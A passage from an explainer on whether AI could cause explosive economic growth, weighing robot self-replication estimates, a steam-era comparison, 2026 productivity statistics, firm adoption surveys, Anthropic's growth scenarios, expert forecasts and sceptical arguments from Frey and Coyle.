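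Chips are harder to assess. Part 2 projects more than 20 million robots after about four years if factories run around the clock. At one kilowatt each, 20 million robots would use about 175 TWh a year, nearly as much as all American data centres used in 2024. On Binder's central assumption about computing needs, they would also require about 670,000 servers with eight AI chips each, drawing 8 gigawatts in total. But plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If robots needed a hundred times the central figure, their servers would draw 800 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the entire United States.

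In the discussion below Part 1, one reader argues that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it could become the main bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings. Another cites computer memory as an example of such a shortage. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once can compensate for long construction times. He acknowledges that he hasn't studied the industry in detail and that his broad categories could hide a bottleneck.

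Construction time matters more as machines reproduce faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Suppose machines could reproduce their own value in six months, but each new factory took a year to come into use. The stock of machines would then double in about ten months, compared with four if new factories came into use immediately. Making the machines twice as productive would shorten the ten months only to seven.

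### Steam and robots, link by link

| | Steam and coal, 1700–1870 | Robots and factories, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| What was scarce | Power to drain deep mines | Human labour |
| Who paid for expansion | Mainly households and trades that needed heat | Investors expecting high returns |
| Energy cost of the loop | Under 4% of the coal in an example mine with an average Newcomen engine | About 1.6 years of a solar plant's output |
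| Time to double | Coal output: 22 to 64 years; steam power: 11 to 14 years | Robots: about a year; electricity: four years, then two |
| Human work | The number of miners grew roughly with output | Almost none |
| End of the fast phase | Deeper seams and competing fuels | Unknown |

The largest difference is how much human work is needed. Steam engines replaced the horses that drove mine pumps, but men still cut the coal, so output could grow only as fast as mines could find workers. The estimates for robots show much faster growth mainly because they assume this limit is gone. If automation is incomplete, growth would depend more on the supply of workers, as it did in coal mining.

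Faster growth also changes which constraints matter. An energy payback time of 1.6 years would have mattered little to an industry that took decades to double, but it would seriously limit one that could otherwise double in seven months.

Growth in coal output slowed gradually, from 3.2% a year to 2.2% between 1870 and 1913, while incomes kept rising. An industrial explosion could also slow because one input became expensive, without ending growth elsewhere.

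### Objections and replies

These estimates can't be tested against any direct precedent. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robots made by human-run industry from robots made by other robots, and points out that existing data constrain only the growth of the first kind. Binder's tables show what industries buy today, but it is an assumption that those industries could work without people.

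Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written about earlier growth models, argues that accumulating capital eventually brings diminishing returns. History supports this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution but earns only about a quarter of income, so it can't explain most of the growth in incomes. Binder answers that returns diminished because nobody could manufacture workers. This is a good reply if robots can do nearly everything, but otherwise the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe would still limit growth.

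The foundation also asks who would buy the output. If owners kept spending their profits on more machines, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But at one doubling a year, output would grow tenfold in about 3.3 years, so ordinary demand might not sustain the boom for long. He also expects countries and companies to keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. This rivalry is a more plausible source of continued demand, especially for weapons.

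Raw materials seem less likely to stop the first few doublings. Part 1 estimates that mines for copper and several other metals would need two to three times as much equipment per ton, which would slow growth only slightly. Oil is a more serious problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of it. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would bring Binder's doubling time closer to two years.

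Governments could also refuse to allow such rapid growth. Binder thinks this would only move the factories elsewhere, since any country that permitted them would soon become much richer. This argument is more convincing for assembly plants than for advanced chips, which depend on suppliers in several countries. A country that allowed rapid growth might still need parts from countries that restricted it.

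## Current data and expert forecasts: whether AI is speeding up growth now

The American economy was growing well in late 2026, but not unusually fast. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's first estimate that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. Quarterly rates vary a lot, however. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, GDP grew by 2.1%. In the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews*, Li (2026) considers this in line with the long-run trend.

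Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, looks stronger. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. According to the same San Francisco Fed report, growth since the start of 2023 has averaged 2.5% a year, still below the 3.3% average during the computer boom of 1996–2004.

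The timing makes it hard to credit AI with this improvement. Productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), so growth slowed while the use of AI was spreading. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the improvement probably has older causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

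### Removing the business cycle

When demand is strong, output per hour can rise because firms run their machines for longer or push their staff harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a data series last updated in August 2026, estimates this effect and removes it. The table splits labour productivity growth into three parts, in per cent at annual rates. The row for capital and skills is labour productivity growth minus total factor productivity growth.

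| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| More capital per hour and more skilled workers | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Using people and machines harder | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Productivity without cyclical effects | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Taken literally, the last row means that American businesses got slightly less output from the same inputs during a year when AI improved rapidly. They are unlikely to have lost know-how, and the estimate is uncertain because statisticians have to infer how hard people and machines are working and keep revising the underlying data. The government has since raised its estimate of labour productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, which would add just under 0.2 percentage points to the four-quarter average. Firms may also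 be spending staff time on learning to use AI before they get any extra output from it.

These figures are good evidence that AI had not raised productivity growth by several points by mid-2026, but they are too noisy to rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point. Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. When output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, the consultancy Capital Economics saw a sign that AI was bringing lasting benefits, but by early 2026 productivity growth had almost stopped. The 3.6% rate in the third quarter of 2026 could also prove temporary.

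### Building data centres and using AI

AI can add to GDP before anyone does useful work with it, because GDP includes spending on new buildings and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. *US-Wirtschaft wächst im dritten Quartal um 3,4 Prozent* (Putzier, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment in the United States will reach 1.9% of GDP.

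Much of this money pays for imported chips, which add nothing to American GDP when a company buys them, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports. If AI investment rises from 1.4% to 1.9% of GDP in one year and 60% of the increase goes on imports, the other 40% adds 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth. The spending itself raises the growth rate only while its share of GDP is rising, so this effect would end if investment then stayed at 1.9%.

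The boom also has indirect effects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI-driven rises in share prices have encouraged richer households to spend more. But data centres compete with other projects for builders and equipment. Investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since early 2025, and computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. The boom's overall contribution to growth is hard to estimate because nobody knows what companies would have built instead.

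Data centres can raise output for years once they are running. So far, rising investment seems to have made workers more productive mainly by giving them more equipment. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence that a new period of fast growth has begun, and do not yet see the broader gains that would show up in total factor productivity. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, expects those gains to come "substantially but gradually", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. He says the building boom is pushing up prices in the meantime.

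### What firms do with AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% did in late 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was useful for about 14% of the work people do, and that people doing that work used it about a tenth of the time.

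On those figures, people were using AI for about 1.4% of all work. If it cut the time needed by 30%, it saved about 0.4% of working time. Labour earns about 60% of income, so the total gain would be roughly 0.25% of output, or 0.07 percentage points a year over the three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. That is more than three times what steam added in 1800–30, but far too little to see in the national figures, even if individual users gain a lot.

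Many companies don't see a gain in their own accounts either. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. Even so, if AI were already cutting costs sharply, more early adopters should have seen an effect on profit.

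Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (summarized by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe could explain the gap between coding and releases. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and approval take as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Downloads may not have kept up because people don't want many more programs than they already have.

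### A normal delay or a small effect

Computers took less time to raise productivity than steam, for which Crafts found a delay of a century or more. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s, but productivity did not surge until the mid-1990s. Abdelrahman and Foerster think the mixed signals of 2026 resemble those of the early 1990s. The researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) point out that a period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight.

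Until people use AI for much more of their work, national figures can't show whether it is following the same course or will never matter much. On either view, the estimate above implies a gain of only about 0.25% of output.

Studies of firms could settle the question sooner. If the problem is delay, the gap between coding activity and software releases should narrow as companies reorganise their testing and approvals, and productivity should rise first in the industries that use AI most. If AI's effect is small, firms will use it for a large share of their work and still produce little more. The results for software so far fit a small effect, but companies have had very little time to reorganise.

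A delay in AI's effect on growth also doesn't indicate whether growth will keep accelerating afterward. The computer boom lasted about nine years, and then productivity growth fell back to 1.5% a year. An AI boom could arrive late and then fade too, unless AI also speeds up research or builds more of the machines it runs on. National accounts would be slow to reveal this feedback loop, because it would start in a few companies and a small part of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues looked for it directly in AI research, but their estimates are too uncertain to show whether it can sustain itself.

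### Anthropic's three scenarios

In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues calculate how much American output would grow by 2030 under different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how often people use it, and how much it helps.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
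| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper shows what would have to happen for growth to reach 15%, but it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and says they are not predictions. Starting from 1.4% in mid-2026, the share of work done with AI would have to double every nine or ten months to reach 30% by 2030. It would have to double about every 13 months in the substantial scenario and every 28 months in the modest one.

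The share in the Census figures rose from 18% to 22%, a rate that would double it in about 28 months, which is close to the modest pace. The true pace is probably faster, because this comparison does not capture increased use by firms that already use AI. The scenarios differ mostly after 2027, and Korinek and colleagues say none of them can be ruled out yet.

The 15.4% also applies to only one year, in which AI is rapidly taking over office work, and is not a forecast of sustained growth. This source of growth would run out once AI had taken over all the work it could do.

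Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. However, self-improvement can affect growth in the model only through the assumed speed of AI progress. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce explosive growth like that in the models of Davidson and colleagues. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. If either of these effects proved strong, growth after 2030 could be much faster than the model implies, but the paper provides no evidence that either will.

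The paper has a potential conflict of interest, since Anthropic sells AI. But Charles Jones, one of its authors, has argued elsewhere that weak links will slow AI's effect on growth, and the model assumes that different tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The important choices are the assumptions for 2030, which readers can change in an online version.

### What economists, forecasters and the public expect

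Most surveyed experts expect much slower growth than in the extreme scenario. In a study published in March 2026, researchers surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with around 2% in official and private forecasts. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4%.

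The economists surveyed expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but thought it would have a limited effect on growth. They could be right, since they know how slowly firms change. But they have only seen technologies that still needed people, so they could be underestimating the effect.

Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use instead of growth, then used their model to estimate the growth each person's answers implied. The median was 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public in the March study predicted when asked directly. The two surveys had different respondents, and only 3,259 people in the August survey answered every question the model needed. Still, people may not realise how much growth their beliefs about AI imply, or the model may overestimate it.

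In *The economic impact of AI*, the consultancy Oxford Economics forecasts that AI will raise American productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade, or roughly 0.34 points a year. Even in its "AI Breakthrough" scenario, output in the G7 countries is only 8% higher by 2060. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, American output gains that much by 2030.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that American growth will rise to 10–15%, and Elon Musk expects growth of more than 4% as early as 2027, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*.

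| Source | Growth a year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics | About 0.34 points extra | Central forecast for productivity over a decade |
| March 2026 survey | 2.5% | Median expectation in all five groups |
| March 2026 survey | About 4% | Experts' forecast if AI progress is rapid |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Baseline for advanced economies over 10 to 15 years |
| August 2026 survey | 5.3% | Growth in 2030 calculated from the public's answers |
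| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Scenarios for 2030, without probabilities |
| Musk | More than 4% | Personal forecast for 2027 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | Personal forecast |

Surveys show what informed people believe, but agreement among them is weak evidence about an event with no close precedent. The gap between 2.5% and 15% comes largely from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, which researchers can measure as it happens.

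Central bankers disagree too. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation", a version of the research loop, and so keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?* reports that Warsh also described a future in which AI investment disappoints, share prices fall, and the economy recovers without the expected productivity gains.

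### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the statement's organisers. The statement had nearly 2,000 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

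The statement says that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results, and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare.

The claim is hedged with "may" and "could". The statement gives no probability, growth rate or date for the transformation, and does not say that it has started or explain what would cause it. As IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'* points out, it also does not call for AI development to slow down. People with very different forecasts could therefore sign it, including Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity was very small. The signatures are good evidence that many leading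 economists take the possibility of a very large change seriously, but not that they expect one.

Growth could also be much faster than during the Industrial Revolution and still be far from explosive. Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2010 that British output per head slightly more than doubled between 1760 and 1870. At the growth rate in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, American output per head would rise by the same proportion in about 15 years.

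### Why AI might add little

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, doubts that AI will raise productivity growth even as much as computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and people could usually trust the results. AI, he says, produces work that looks finished but may be wrong, so someone with the right expertise has to check it. He calls this extra work a "verification tax".

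Suppose a legal brief takes ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and a lawyer checks it in three, the work goes two and a half times as fast. If checking takes nine hours, AI saves no time. Once checking takes most of the time, a faster AI hardly helps. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers were about 19% slower with AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about current systems. Frey's argument that checking limits the gains from AI is strongest in law, medicine and finance, where errors are serious and hard to spot. It is weaker where a computer can test the work, and it would be much weaker if AI became reliable enough that people stopped checking.

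The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that growth comes from meeting people's needs, so a technology's abilities alone do not determine how much it adds. When a technology succeeds, its products become cheap and their share of spending shrinks. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. If AI makes office work just as cheap, she expects people to spend a larger share of their money on other things, especially those that depend on human relationships.

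Coyle's examples show that a technology can transform an economy without continuing to drive its growth. The total gain can still be large, since electricity made much of modern industry possible before its share shrank. Her argument is a stronger objection to the idea that very fast growth could last for decades, unless machines also take over the work that now depends on people.

The Korea Times essay argues that AI will do little for care, construction, hospitality and personal services. It could help manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by just 20%. The essay adds that data centres could push up energy prices, that longer lives would require more spending on care, and that a stock-market crash could cause a recession.

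The 20% may be too low, because office work exists in every industry. Korinek and colleagues count 62% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Even on the essay's own figures, an extra 20% of output over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. That would nearly double American growth and is more than four times what steam added at its peak. Over fifty years, the same gain would add less than 0.4 points a year.
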